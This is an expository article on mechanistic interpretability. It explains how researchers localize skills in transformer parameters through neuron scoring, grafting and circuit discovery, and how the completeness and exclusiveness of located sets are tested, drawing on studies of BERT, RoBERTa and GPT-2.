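# Completeness and exclusiveness of localized parameter sets in neural networks

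## What it means to locate a skill in a network's parameters

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming text. Its behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, a large collection of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Even RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, has on the order of 100 million of them. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand and they carry no labels, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they do. These researchers often claim that a particular skill or fact is located in a small part of the network, such as a few thousand weights or four neurons. Finding such a part is called localization.

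A claim that a skill is located in a particular set of parameters can be wrong in two ways. The set may be incomplete because it leaves out parameters that help produce the skill, or it may not be exclusive because its parameters also affect unrelated behaviour. Both failures matter most when somebody acts on the claim, either by overwriting the located weights or by restricting further training to them.

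### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so every token position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, through which earlier layers pass results to later ones. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP.

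Attention moves information between token positions through several parallel units called attention heads. Write $X$ for the matrix of incoming vectors, one row per token. Each head multiplies $X$ by its own three weight matrices to get queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)V$ (a scaling factor is omitted here). The softmax turns each row of query-key scores into proportions that add up to one, so each token receives a weighted average of the value vectors. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the result into a form the layer can add to the residual stream.

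The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) handles each position separately:

$$a = f(xW_{up} + b_1), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = aW_{down} + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets called biases. Each entry $a_i$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron's weights are column $i$ of $W_{up}$, which determines what inputs make $a_i$ large, and row $i$ of $W_{down}$, which the MLP adds to its output in proportion to $a_i$. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons per layer. The model has 36,864 of these neurons in total, with 1,536 weights each, not counting biases, and each MLP matrix has about 2.4 million weights.

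The value $a_i$ is an activation, which the model recomputes for every token of every input, whereas the weights are parameters and stay the same across inputs. The literature blurs this distinction. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, define a neuron by its weights and point out that Dai and colleagues use the same word for the activation. The distinction matters because most experiments that look for a skill intervene on activations, while the conclusions and applications drawn from them concern parameters.

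### Ablation, noising and denoising

Researchers test whether a component (any part treated as a unit, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole matrix) matters by changing its output while the model runs. Ablation switches the component off, most crudely by setting its output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it slightly more principled to insert the component's average output over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Researchers can also insert the component's output from a different input. The choice of replacement affects the result. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it puts the network into a state that normal text would not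 produce. A drop in performance may then reflect this abnormal state as much as the missing component.

For a single neuron, some of these interventions are equivalent to fixed changes in the parameters. The neuron contributes $a_i$ times its row of $W_{down}$, so holding $a_i$ at zero on every token is equivalent to deleting that row. Holding $a_i$ at its average is equivalent to deleting the row and shifting the bias $b_2$ by a constant. Inserting the value from another input doesn't correspond to any fixed change of weights, because the inserted value depends on which input supplied it.

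Activation patching is the most informative of these interventions, and it can be done in two directions. Suppose the normal prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". Noising copies activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the replaced activations were necessary. Denoising copies activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations were sufficient to restore the behaviour.

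The two directions do not mirror each other, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda makes clear. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by means of two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising either of them breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron alone restores the completion, while denoising the head alone does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. So denoising finds only the neuron, although the head does half the work. The reason is that the neuron's activation in the normal run already has the head's contribution in it. "Sufficient" in this setting means sufficient once everything upstream has done its job. (Where two components can stand in for each other, the pattern reverses and noising them one at a time finds neither.)

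The results of such experiments also depend on how the prompts differ. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" identifies the components that distinguish the two people. The comparison misses any components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they behave identically on both prompts, even though the model could not answer without them.

### Three ways of finding a set

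**Scoring neurons.** Dai and colleagues gave BERT-base fill-in queries such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored every MLP neuron by its contribution to the correct answer. They imagine raising the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and add up, along the way, how steeply the answer's probability $P$ responds:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

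In practice they approximate the integral with 20 steps. Because the formula varies one neuron and leaves the rest alone, the exact integral equals the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. The score is therefore equivalent to a single-neuron ablation, and it measures what the neuron adds while all the others are working.

They then kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, and of these only the ones that recurred across most paraphrases of the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to wording or syntax. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, though that number partly reflects the team's target, because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons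 picked only for high activation. This is good evidence that the method finds neurons that matter, but about 70% of the probability remained, on average, with every located neuron off.

Wang and colleagues instead scored each neuron by how well its activation predicts the label. They first applied prompt tuning to RoBERTa-base, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains only a few extra vectors placed in front of the input. For each neuron, they recorded the average activation on one of these vectors, then predicted one label when the activation was above that average and the other when it was below. On a two-way sentiment task, a single neuron reached 91.6% accuracy, against 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. A neuron could track the label without contributing to the answer, so the team also added random noise to the top-ranked neurons and, for comparison, to randomly chosen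 ones. Performance fell much further when the noise was in the top-ranked neurons. Neurons found on other tasks of the same type also mattered more than neurons from unrelated tasks, which suggests that the located neurons are specific to a type of task, such as sentiment analysis, more than to one dataset.

**Circuit discovery.** A circuit includes the connections between components as well as the components. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, describe a version that suits questions about parameters. The model becomes a graph whose nodes are weight matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in the attention heads, $W_{up}$ and $W_{down}$ in the MLPs) and whose edges are the routes by which the output of one matrix reaches another. For each edge they swap in the activation from a different input along that route alone and measure how far the model's output moves.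 An edge stays in the circuit if the effect exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$I(W_i \to W_j) = |L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(W_i \to W_j)) - L(x)| > \tau$$

Here $L$ stands for the model's output scores and "do" for the intervention. The aim is to find a small subgraph that, when run alone, produces output close to the full model's on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only that the subgraph passes a test of sufficiency, not that it is minimal.

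A circuit has to be converted into a set of parameters, because its edges are not stored numbers. Chen and colleagues describe a simple conversion in which training can change the matrices that appear as nodes in the circuit and all the others are frozen. This loses information, because two circuits that connect the same matrices differently yield the same set of parameters. The set also includes every weight in each matrix, even if the task uses only a few. In a model the size of BERT-base, a single MLP matrix contributes more than two million parameters.

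The third route, learning a mask, works directly on weights without intervening on activations. It starts from a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) and searches for a mask that selects the smallest set of changed weights that accounts for the improvement. The phrase "skill localization" comes from this approach.

### Grafting

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced the term. Their reasoning was that fine-tuning can change hundreds of millions of weights, and a priori one would expect a newly learned skill to spread over all of them. To test this, they build a hybrid of the two models. Let $\theta_{pre}$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{ft}$ the weights after it, and $\gamma$ a mask, a list with a 1 or a 0 for every weight. The grafted model is

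$$\bar{\theta}_{ft}(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{ft} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{pre}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Wherever the mask has a 1, the hybrid takes the fine-tuned value; everywhere else it keeps the pre-trained value. One can also write this as $\theta_{pre} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{ft} - \theta_{pre})$, which makes plain that the mask selects changes to weights.

The goal is to find a mask with very few 1s whose hybrid still does well on the task. There are too many masks to try them all, so the team lets each entry vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and improves the mask by gradient descent for 100 steps. The initial mask selects the weights that moved most during fine-tuning. At small sizes, it recovers much less of the performance than the optimized mask.

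The main experiments use RoBERTa-base and 13 classification tasks, mostly from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. A mask covering at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500 weights, was enough to keep at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task with 4,096 training examples per class. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. With only 64 training examples per class, three tasks kept 93 to 94% of the original accuracy. GPT-2, an early text-generating model, needed a mask five times as dense.

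The 95% figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because a model gets many answers right without any of the fine-tuned weights. Panigrahi and colleagues also report results for a random mask of the same size, which is in effect a random-set control and gives a better baseline. The last column below is calculated from that baseline.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Learned mask (0.01%) | Random mask (0.01%) | Share of the gain over random that the learned mask keeps |
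|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 101% |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 | 94% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 50.7 | 91% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 51.6 | 88% |

The scores are accuracy in percent, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The result is impressive even by this stricter count. A random mask a hundred times larger improves on the small random one by at most two points, so the location of the 8,500 weights clearly matters.

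How well a skill can be localized depends on how the model was trained. The results above come from models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. In models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative, no sparse mask performed well unless training included a penalty that discouraged weights from moving. So whether a skill has a compact location depends partly on the optimizer, and two equally accurate models could differ in whether they have a small graft at all.

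#### Overlap between tasks

In the same paper, Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether different skills occupy different weights. They fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and learned a separate mask for each. The abstract describes the resulting regions as "almost disjoint", but between any two tasks, 7% to 43% of one task's region also belonged to the other's. Related pairs, such as two sentiment datasets, were towards the upper end. Even 7% is large compared with chance, since two random sets that each covered 0.01% of the weights would share only about one in ten thousand of their weights.

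They also tested the effect of grafting each region alone. A task's own region recovered between 82% and 97% of the improvement from fine-tuning on that task. Related tasks often improved too, but unrelated ones mostly gained little, and some got worse. In one case, grafting a region lowered accuracy on another task below the pre-trained level by more than multi-task training had raised it. These results fit their interpretation that a region helps its own task and a few similar ones. However, a region that helps only one task can still disturb others, which is the main concern for anyone who wants to edit a model.

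#### Why a good graft is not the whole mechanism

The 8,500 weights located for sentiment analysis in RoBERTa cannot do the task alone. In the graft, the weights outside the mask keep their pre-trained values, so the hybrid still has more than 99.99% of a working language model, including what it learned about words and grammar. Panigrahi and colleagues also looked for masks that would preserve the skill with all other weights set to zero. Without retraining, none did, even when the mask kept 90% of the network. Zeroing a tenth of a network is a drastic intervention, and the test does not show which of the missing weights the task needed.

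The random masks in the table support the same conclusion. With essentially no fine-tuned weights, the model already classifies 77.8% of film reviews correctly, so most of the ability was there before fine-tuning began. The graft locates the adjustment that raises accuracy from 77.8% to 92.4%, which can be very small because it modifies mechanisms the model already has.

The located parameters also don't account for every effect of fine-tuning on the model's behaviour on the task. The grafted models are much better calibrated than the fully fine-tuned ones, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. On QNLI, the calibration error falls from 10.2 to 1.0. The grafted models also transfer better. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the full model scores 62.1% on a related dataset, SNLI, and the grafted model scores 80.1%. The team takes this as a sign that the graft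 captures the core of the skill and leaves overfitting behind, which is plausible. But it also means that the changes outside the mask affected behaviour on these tasks, which accuracy on the original test set didn't reveal because the two models' scores matched.

Another way to choose a mask is to rank weights by their Fisher information, which is roughly how sensitive the pre-trained model's predictions are to each weight. On SST-2, such a mask reached 90.8%, compared with 92.4% for the learned mask of the same size, though the two overlapped by only about 9%. On QNLI it did far worse, reaching 65.1% compared with 84.7%. So at least for sentiment, a largely different set of weights performs nearly as well.

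Grafting is in effect denoising applied to parameters. The pre-trained model corresponds to the corrupted run and the fine-tuned model to the normal run. If the graft succeeds, the inserted values are sufficient for the skill, given the pre-trained values elsewhere. To test whether they are *necessary*, one would put pre-trained values inside the mask, keep fine-tuned values everywhere else, and check whether the skill disappears. A high graft score is compatible with either result.

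### What people do with located sets

Editing was among the earliest uses of localization. Dai and colleagues changed the MLP weights attached to knowledge neurons to update individual facts and erase whole relations without retraining, and reported a moderate influence on other knowledge. Unlearning similarly aims to remove something from a trained model, such as private data from its training text. Wang and colleagues compressed their model to about two thirds of its parameters by keeping only the top skill neurons active, which made it run 1.4 times as fast.

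The most general use of localization is to restrict fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues call the pattern "locate-then-update": find the components responsible for a target skill, freeze everything else, and train. This is meant to improve the target skill while preserving the model's other abilities, since most of its weights cannot change. Panigrahi and colleagues tried a related method for learning tasks in sequence, which normally causes a model to forget the earlier ones. After ordinary training on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2, accuracy on QNLI was 67.5%, compared with 88.0% for a model trained only on QNLI. When they trained each task only inside its own region, excluding any weights already assigned to earlier tasks, QNLI accuracy was 86.5% after all three. However, the method requires knowing the task at test time and resetting the weights of all later tasks to their pre-trained values,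 so the experiment does not show that QNLI accuracy would have stayed high if the later regions had kept their trained weights.

These uses depend on completeness and exclusiveness to different degrees. Unlearning mostly needs completeness, because a fact may survive removal of the located set if that set covers only part of what stores it. Editing needs exclusiveness, because changing a weight that also serves another function will affect that function too. Restricted fine-tuning needs both, because frozen weights will hinder training if the new skill requires them, and freezing will not protect other abilities that depend on the trainable weights.

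A set of parameters is complete for a skill if it includes everything in the model that contributes to the skill, including any backups that take over only when the main route fails. It is exclusive if it contributes to nothing else. Neither property implies the other. The entire network is complete for any skill but not exclusive, while a single neuron that served only one fact would be exclusive but incomplete if other neurons served the same fact.

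Chen and colleagues start their fine-tuning experiments from the claim that localization often lacks both completeness and exclusiveness. They cite one study for each property, which is thin support for "often". The first is a 2025 paper on the completeness of circuits, by an overlapping group of authors, and the second is a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues on whether localization tells us where to edit. The second paper concerns uniqueness rather than exclusiveness, because it tests whether edits work best at the located place or would work as well elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also use "non-exclusivity" elsewhere for redundant components that can replace one another. A parameter set can serve only one skill even if other sets could replace it, so evidence against uniqueness is not by itself evidence against exclusiveness.

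## What completeness requires and how it is tested

A circuit can perform a task almost as well as the whole model and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a way to detect this. (They are a different team from the one that located skill neurons.) Write $M$ for the full model and $C$ for a circuit inside it. $F(C)$ is the average score on the task when only $C$ runs normally, with everything else ablated, and $F(M)$ is the score of the intact model. The sign $\setminus$ means "without". They define three criteria:

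- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- Completeness: for every subset $K \subseteq C$, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small, so the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same components.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in $C$ there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so $v$ makes a difference at least once certain other components are gone.

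Their toy example shows how a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either one works. $C_1$ alone is then perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still succeeds through $C_2$. This large gap in performance shows that the circuit is incomplete. The minimality test also needs a subset $K$, because in the full circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one component of $C_1$ changes performance only if $C_2$ has already been removed.

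### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

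Ablating a head meant replacing its output with its average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This erases information about which name appears twice but preserves whatever stays constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
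|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the following position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
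| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

The team found the backups by accident while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had changed their behaviour in response. The negative heads suppressed the right answer less, and one began to promote it. Heads that had contributed slightly became the main contributors. The team added the eight strongest heads not already in a group as backups, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers.

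### How complete the circuit is

With the backups included, the circuit's score is within 0.46 of the model's, so it recovers 87% of the performance. Testing completeness in full would mean checking every subset of the circuit. A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, which for 26 heads is about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They drew ten at random, they removed each group of heads as a whole, and they ran a greedy search, which builds up $K$ one head at a time. At each step the search draws ten candidate heads and adds the one that does most to widen the gap between circuit and model. (The pseudocode in their appendix differs from this description. It picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score, so a search aimed directly at the gap might find worse cases.)

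The circuit looked complete when tested on random subsets and whole groups, where the gaps were small. The greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's score. One such subset consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these subsets cut across the groups, the team could not tell from them what the circuit lacked. The circuit fails the definition, which requires a small gap for *every* subset, and the team acknowledges that it does not pass the hardest tests. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the completeness test as a comparison under random ablations, a much weaker requirement that this circuit meets.

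The team also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure it was better than the full circuit. But when the team removed random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model kept working and the circuit failed, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. When the team instead used greedy search to find the removals that made each circuit differ most from the model, the differences were similarly large for both circuits. The full circuit, with twice as many heads, was therefore more complete in ordinary cases but not clearly better in the worst case.

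All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them narrowly. The circuit's logit difference is 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads ablated and 1.01 with one of them restored. For two of the backup heads, the best available $K$ gives a change of 0.04 (from 0.41 to 0.45), about 1% of the model's score.

These results concern attention heads only. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all the circuit tests, but the task needs them too. When they ablated every MLP except the first in a separate experiment, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model scored the wrong name above the correct one. Even a circuit that passed every subset test would therefore not be a complete set of *parameters* for this task. Retraining only the weights of these 26 heads would leave frozen many weights that the task depends on.

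### Removing the circuit

Later researchers mostly replaced the subset test with a single measurement. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain that sampling too few subsets can make the original score unreliable. The alternative is to remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far the output moves:

$$D(M \setminus C \,\|\, M)$$

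Here $D$ is a distance between the two outputs, such as the KL divergence between their probability distributions. Researchers also use the drop in accuracy. They treat a large value of either as evidence of completeness, reasoning that if the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task.

This removal test corresponds to one of the $2^n$ checks in the original definition. If $K$ is empty, the completeness condition reduces to faithfulness. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the condition compares the model without the circuit to the model with everything ablated, and the gap is small when both fail equally. Measuring faithfulness and removal therefore tests only the empty subset and the whole circuit, not the subsets in between.

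The removal test alone can miss components that work together. Suppose a step needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, as in an AND gate. Removing $A_1$ is enough to stop the step, so a set containing only $A_1$ passes. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set that does best on removal needs only one input from each AND gate. They also prove that the smallest set that does best on faithfulness needs only one input from each OR gate, where either input is enough. Using both tests catches both errors.

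Even together, they can overlook a backup. Take a model that needs $A$ and also needs either $B$ or its backup $B'$, and suppose the located set is $\{A, B\}$:

| Removed components $K$ | Located set without $K$ | Model without $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | works | works |
| $A$ and $B$ | fails | fails |
| $B$ only | fails | works |

The set is faithful, and removing it breaks the model because $B'$ cannot function without $A$. Only the intermediate check in the last row shows that $B'$ is missing. The heads in GPT-2 small have roughly this structure, with the S-inhibition heads as $A$, the name movers as $B$ and the backup name movers as $B'$. The circuit that scored 0.24 after the S-inhibition heads were ablated still had its backup name movers, which suggests that the backups also depend on the S-inhibition heads.

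A set can also pass the removal test merely because removing it breaks the model. When Wang and colleagues ablated only the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the logit difference changed sign. A set containing just that MLP would therefore look nearly complete for indirect object identification under the removal test, although it includes none of the heads that find and copy the name.

The risk is greater with zero ablation because it puts the network in an abnormal state. For activations, researchers can avoid this by inserting values from another input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) write in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that they know of no similar technique for parameters, so removal tests on located weights are particularly hard to interpret.

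In practice the test often fails to distinguish good circuits from poor ones. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports faithfulness for circuits from several discovery methods and for their complements (everything outside each circuit). The circuits differed in quality, but their complements all scored low. On the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC Challenge, the complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2, and so did randomly constructed circuits. The paper cites the low scores as evidence that its circuits are necessary, but also notes that a circuit and its complement can both fail because neither is a working mechanism on its own.

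*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows how easily circuits reach the maximum completeness score. It covers 75 circuits in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six, which had a completeness score of 0.998. These results are strong evidence that the circuits contain something the task needs, but they don't establish whether any circuit contains *everything* the task needs.

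Even when scores are below the ceiling, the removal test can distinguish between circuits that are about equally faithful. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, but removing them did noticeably more damage.

### Dependence on the ablation and on the inputs

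All of these scores depend on how the researcher ablates components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then measured the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit again, changing one choice at a time from the version that had given 87%:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. With token positions kept separate, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the model. This is a troubling result, because that version best matches the circuit as its discoverers had described it.
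- Inserting activations from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered the scores.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered them too.
- Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging, instead of dividing one average by the other, gave substantially higher scores.

The scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations. Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% therefore describes a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others, rather than one that reliably scores about 87%. Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness, but completeness has the same problem because both terms in the completeness gap are scores of this kind.

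Some of this variation reflects ambiguity about what the task includes. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its mechanism is known in advance. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. A complete circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not when activations are inserted from another input, which preserves it. Similarly, the averages used for GPT-2 small preserve the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads need not include the components that work this out.

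The accuracy expected when a model fails a task also depends on the ablation method. In tests of a circuit for recalling which of three sports a player is known for, replacing activations throughout the model with averages gives about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Replacing them with activations from another prompt gives 0%, because the other prompt always concerns a player of a different sport and its activations carry that wrong answer. An accuracy of zero after removal may therefore mean that the inserted activations are supplying a wrong answer.

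Completeness also depends on the choice of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on one task with circuits found on an equal mixture of two. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits limited to the top 5% of the model's connections, a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both, while one found on the mixture was. A claim of completeness therefore has to specify the inputs and the ablation as well as the skill.

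### Statistical tests of published circuits

A small gap or a large drop means little without a standard of comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops three strict tests to provide one.

For equivalence, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, the score of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the score of the intact model. This is a stricter form of the removal test, because performance may collapse while some information about the task survives. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of that path's edges. Removing any real circuit edge should have a larger effect than removing most such random edges, which are presumably useless.

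The tests covered two compiled circuits with known mechanisms and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Those four identify indirect objects, repeat earlier text (induction), complete a date range with a later year (greater-than), and predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (docstring).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
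| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit, which passes the minimality test in the main text but fails it in the appendix. The indirect object circuit came closest to equivalence among the circuits from trained models, but outperformed GPT-2 small on only 24% of inputs. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

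A circuit passes the independence test when no dependence is detected, but Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses real dependence. The induction circuit passed on a dataset of only 40 text sequences. The measured dependence was tiny in every case, including 0.001 for induction, which passed, and 0.000 after rounding for greater-than, which failed. These values are not strictly comparable across tasks, but they show that failing the test does not necessarily mean a large part of the skill survives outside the circuit.

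They also ran looser tests that compare each circuit with random ones. All four circuits from trained models were more faithful than most random circuits, and removing them did more damage than removing equally large random sets of edges from the rest of the model. So these circuits capture something specific to their tasks, even though most fail the strict tests. However, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when they inserted activations from altered prompts, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

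### What current benchmarks score

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit discovery methods, has two circuit metrics, and both measure faithfulness. They use a normalised score, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) writes as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is performance on the task and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A method produces circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and the benchmark plots $f$ against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition between discovery methods, uses the same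 two metrics.

CPR can reward a method for leaving out part of the mechanism. Without its two negative heads, the indirect object circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so $f$ rises above 1. CMD counts that excess as an error, but it does not penalise a circuit for leaving out backup heads. The 13-head circuit's score differs from the full model's by 0.1, so it would rank above the 26-head circuit that includes the backups if the two were judged by that distance.

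## Why redundant paths are left out of the located set

Most circuit discovery methods test a connection by cutting it while the rest of the model keeps running. If the connection has a working substitute, the output hardly changes and the method discards the connection. It may then discard the substitute for the same reason. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on circuit completeness builds on this observation to explain which connections each kind of search will miss.

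They consider AND gates, which need both inputs; OR gates, which need only one; and ADDER gates, which sum the independent contributions of both inputs.

Their toy network has an AND gate, $B_1 = A_1 \wedge A_2$, an OR gate, $B_2 = A_3 \vee A_4$, and an adder, $C = B_1 + B_2$. Only $C$ feeds the output. If every $A$ is 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run, then $C$ is 2 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the value of $C$ after an intervention on a single connection.

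| Connection | $C$ after noising it (normally 2) | $C$ after denoising it (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1 \to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $A_2 \to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $A_3 \to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $A_4 \to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $B_1 \to C$ | 1 | 1 |
| $B_2 \to C$ | 1 | 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate and both inputs of the sum, but neither input of the OR gate. Denoising finds the OR inputs but misses the AND inputs. According to the first corollary, both methods can recover complete sums, but only noising can recover complete AND gates and only denoising can recover complete OR gates. Most discovery methods use only noising, so they systematically miss redundant inputs.

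The second corollary is the result about smallest sets mentioned earlier. One input per OR gate is enough for faithfulness, and one per AND gate is enough for the removal test, but both kinds of set need every input of a sum. To keep $C$ at 2, a circuit needs $A_1$, $A_2$ and both inputs of $C$, but only one of $A_3$ and $A_4$. The smallest faithful circuit therefore has five of the six connections, and any search that penalises size will drop a path that works.

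The proofs assume that each gate's receiving component feeds the output directly, so they do not apply to chains of gates. In the toy network, cutting the two inputs of $C$ reduces the output from 2 to 0, so a set of only those two connections gets the best possible removal score without including any of the $A$s.

### What different searches recover

Practical methods don't all test connections in isolation, so they miss different amounts.

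Greedy search methods such as ACDC work backwards from the output and permanently remove each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. In the toy network, the search might test $A_3 \to B_2$ first, find no change and remove it. When it then tests $A_4 \to B_2$, no substitute is left, so removing this connection lowers the output and the search keeps it. If it had tested $A_4 \to B_2$ first, it would have kept $A_3 \to B_2$ instead. The search order determines which of two equally good paths ends up in the circuit.

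Linear estimation, as in edge attribution patching (EAP), avoids running a separate ablation for every connection. It estimates each ablation's effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that activation. All other connections stay on, so when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), neither gets a high estimate.

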